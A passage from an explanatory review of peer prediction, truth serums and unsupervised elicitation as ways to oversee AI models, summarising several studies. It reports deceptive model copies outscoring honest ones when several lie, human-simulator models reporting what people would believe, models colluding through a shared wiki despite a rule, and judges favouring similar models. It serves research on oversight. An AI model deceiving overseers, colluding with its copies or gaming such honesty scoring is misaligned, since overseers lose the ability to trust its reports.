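The paper's first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher payoff. The proof again uses the fact that altering a signal can't make it more informative about something else. But the proof covers only participants whose reports depend only on their own conclusions, such as one that always says "yes" when it concludes "no". This excludes a human simulator in the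 vault, which concludes "gone" after every theft but reports "gone" when the picture shows an empty stand and "there" when it shows old footage.

The other theorem, mentioned earlier, lets beliefs differ, though not too wildly. With probability at least 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε by being dishonest alone, provided that the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

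(16B/ε) × log(B/ε + K/δ).

K is the number of possible answers. B limits how strongly one answer can bear on another and how far beliefs can differ. If B is 2, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and there are four possible answers, the theorem requires about 1,470 participants and the same number of experts. If the answers can be any text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each, even with the same B. Smaller groups may work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The experiments used far smaller groups.

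### Weak experts and strong liars

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to reverse the damage without using any correct answers. Four copies of the original model, one with instructions to deceive, answered questions from 85 subjects. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. The researchers then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

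This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than rewarding answers that a 7-billion-parameter judge rated highly. But three of the four copies were honest, so an honest answer usually had other honest answers to predict. The model also learned from a fixed set of answers, so it could not discover new ways to raise its score.

The researchers also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest copies of a model from copies instructed to deceive. Judges that rated answers from 1 to 10 did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it generally worked better as the gap grew. The researchers think this is because a strong expert can work out the answer without Alice, whereas a weak expert relies much more on what she says, so a misleading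 answer lowers her score more.

The trend is not smooth. In one test, an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5 7B answered the same questions. The honest copy scored higher on 79% of questions when the expert had 360 million parameters, 44% when it had 3 billion and 74% when it had 7 billion. Peer prediction was also less useful for finding correct answers than for finding honest ones. With the best expert, its scores correlated with correctness at 0.19, compared with 0.24 for a 7-billion-parameter judge. Averaged by subject, the scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02) and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56).

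Most of the deceptive models were following instructions to deceive. The researchers repeated the test with a model that had learned to mislead people through training on human approval, and found a similar trend. But all the questions came from benchmarks with known answers, so the experiments don't show what happens when no person could find out the truth.

The scores also depended on how many participants lied. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single liar among four participants scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three lied, the liars scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored better when two lied, and results were mixed when three did. The liars were not trying to coordinate, but they were copies of one model with the same instructions, which was apparently enough to make their answers useful for predicting each other. Qiu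 and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover collusion.

### How often models make the same mistake

Using models from different companies may not solve this problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined questions that two models both got wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs from a group of 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

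Some of this agreement probably arises because one wrong option is more tempting than the others, which would make people agree too. But the models also seem to have something in common. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

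Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

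Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when compared only with models from other developers. All nine models used as judges also gave higher marks to models more like themselves, after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5 7B, to be right, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, by 51% to 41%.

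A strong model trained on a weak model's labels also improved more on tasks where the two had made less similar mistakes. These findings are correlations from multiple-choice tests, and the models tested are now well behind the best. The researchers could not make a model less similar to others without also making it less capable, so they could not test whether similarity itself caused them.

Correlated errors undermine peer prediction because a mistake that two models share helps to predict their answers just as the truth does. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use several judges built on different base models. Each judge decides whether an answer is correct, and its payment depends on how its verdicts relate to another judge's:

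P(both "yes") × P(both "no") − P("yes", "no") × P("no", "yes").

They compute this on two separate batches of questions and multiply the results. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores zero. The researchers report accuracy gains of more than 10% over existing methods, and some models with 7 billion parameters matched or beat models with 65 billion.

As with the shared camera reading earlier, repeating a misleading cue can score higher than answering honestly. If the cue points to "yes" half the time and both judges repeat it, the formula gives 0.25, compared with 0.09 for two honest judges who are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from judges assumed to be truthful and keeping them close to their original behaviour. This is a reasonable precaution when developers have truthful judges to start from.

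### A group of human simulators

Models may share a way of answering as well as a few mistaken beliefs. If developers train several models on the verdicts of similar evaluators, all of them may learn to report what those evaluators would believe. Copies of one trained model would certainly share that habit.

In Qiu and colleagues' method, the expert sees the question with or without Alice's answer, so Alice earns nothing for information the expert could get from the question alone. Suppose the question about the vault includes the camera picture. The table gives the source's average score, in bits per night, assuming the expert has learned from past nights how each participant answers.

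| Source | Target | Expert can't interpret the picture | Expert can interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | Human simulator | 0.33 | 0 |
| Direct reporter | Human simulator | 0.23 | 0 |
| Human simulator | Direct reporter | 0.23 | 0 |
| Direct reporter | Direct reporter | 0.47 | 0.24 |

If the expert can't interpret the picture, a direct reporter that joins a group of simulators scores less than they do. If the expert can interpret it, the direct reporter and the simulators all score zero. A group made up only of direct reporters scores best in both cases, but no simulator has a reason to switch to direct reporting alone, just as none of the raters who all leave out the same fact has a reason to include it alone.

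This complicates the finding that weak experts work best. A picture of a diamond is easy to interpret, but an expert with 135 million parameters may be unable to predict whether a human engineer would accept a long program. Two models that both predict the engineer's verdict would then score well by agreeing. A stronger expert could predict the verdict from the program itself, so the two models would get less credit for agreeing on it.

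An earlier study of written reviews had the same problem. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) scored a review of a scientific paper by how well it helped a language model predict another review. Two reviews that only restate the abstract can predict each other quite well, even if neither reviewer has read the paper. An improved version gives the language model the abstract first, so that a review earns credit only for what it adds to the abstract.

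On reviews from a machine-learning conference, both versions gave human reviews the highest average score, followed by reviews from GPT-4 and then GPT-3.5. Showing the abstract first widened the gap between human and AI reviews. Today's models might do much better, but the correction doesn't depend on which models write the reviews. It requires evaluators to identify the information that reviewers might share, which is much easier for an abstract than for everything a person might conclude from a plan and a video.

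*Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) scores students' reviews of each other's homework by comparing them with the instructor's review rather than with other students' reviews. The resulting scores matched the students' overall grades better than the instructor's own marks for the reviews did. The instructor's review is a safer standard than another student's opinion, but only because the instructor can tell whether the homework is correct.

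### One model as its own witness

Some researchers look for agreement within a single model instead. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a set of unlabelled claims and search for the "true" and "false" labels that best predict one another according to the model. They maximise

α × Σ log P(label of claim i | claim i, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions,

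where α sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is needed because giving every claim the same label would also make the labels easy to predict. A typical contradiction is marking two different answers to the same mathematical problem as correct. Since trying every combination would take far too long, the search starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time.

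The researchers then trained models on these labels. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of models trained on correct labels. For the task of choosing the more helpful and harmless reply, the comparison models were trained on ordinary human labels instead.

| Task | Labels found by the search | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematical solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) |
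| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) |
| Choosing the better reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |
| Guessing an author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct) |

People were only 60% accurate on the last task, so the method found something that the model could do and its human labellers could not. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's own human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

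The method can find only concepts that are already prominent, or *salient*, in the model. When the researchers decided that the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. This limit is obvious, since nothing in the task indicated this criterion. More worryingly, the model may have a salient concept that resembles the truth but differs from it in the cases that matter.

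One such concept is what people would say. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applied the same method to predicting how particular groups of people answer opinion surveys. On one survey, its labels led to 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for the groups' real answers. On another, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. So labels that predict one another can describe a population's opinions as well as they describe mathematical correctness. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect this. It treats such methods as favouring the behaviour that is, as a whole, most likely under the original model, which learned mostly from human writing.

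Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when a prompt gives a model something other than the truth to base its answers on. They used a variant of Wen and colleagues' method that takes less compute, along with several kinds of probe. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two mathematical solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Canavan and colleagues warn that developers might not notice such a failure, because they would use these methods mainly where they have no correct answers to compare with.

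A truth serum can also use a group of answers sampled from a single model. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, trained a model not to give in to users who push a wrong answer. For each question, they sampled a group of responses from the model, each containing an answer and a forecast of how the group would answer. They used the Bayesian truth serum as the reward, so training needed no answer key. Under pressure from users, the model changed 4% of its answers after training, down from 23% before, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%.

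The researchers also tried three related scoring methods. The one that gave rarer answers higher scores also reduced the problem, but the other two did not. This suggests that rewarding surprising answers matters more than rewarding agreement, although the researchers call this a conjecture because they tested only four methods on one dataset.

Mytsyk and colleagues point out that their method, like the original truth serum, aims at the respondent's own belief rather than the correct answer. But their proof assumes that the copies' private opinions vary from sample to sample, as they do when a model is unsure. If the predictor in the vault is certain that the diamond is gone, every copy holds the same opinion. If they all say "gone" and forecast that everyone will, each answer earns ln(1/1) = 0. They also earn 0 if they all say "there" and forecast that everyone will, so the score doesn't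 favour honest answers.

### Coordinating without communicating

Participants in peer prediction could also score well by basing their reports on the same arbitrary signal, such as whether the vault plan has an even number of steps. If they can't communicate, they have to choose that signal independently, much as two strangers who have to meet in a city without arranging a place might both go to the main railway station. Copies of one model may coordinate more easily because the same options stand out to all of them.

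In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of coordination with a quiz. Each copy of a model had only half the answers in its notes. The copies shared a wiki but could open a page only by typing its exact title, so they had to guess the titles of pages where other copies might have written the missing answers. The rules prohibited sharing answers, and the prompt did not mention that the other players were copies of the same model. The researchers counted how often a copy found a missing answer on another copy's page and used it.

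Across five models, this happened in an average of 17% of cases with two copies and 56% with 128. With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13% to 93% depending on the model, mainly because some models posted their answers much more often than others. More capable models did not necessarily collude more. With 16 copies, Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded while the rule was in place, but did so in 55% of cases when the researchers removed it.

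Groups that mixed two models colluded less than the average of the two single-model groups, weighted by each model's share of the mixed group. The two models tended to choose different page titles, so copies of each model mostly found pages written by other copies of that model. This supports using participants from different developers, at least against arbitrary signals. However, the quiz didn't involve peer prediction, and the copies could learn from what others had written on the wiki.

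Mixing models may help less against human simulation. Qwen and Gemma chose different titles for a wiki page, but both learned from human writing, so they can probably predict equally well what a person would conclude from a picture of a diamond.
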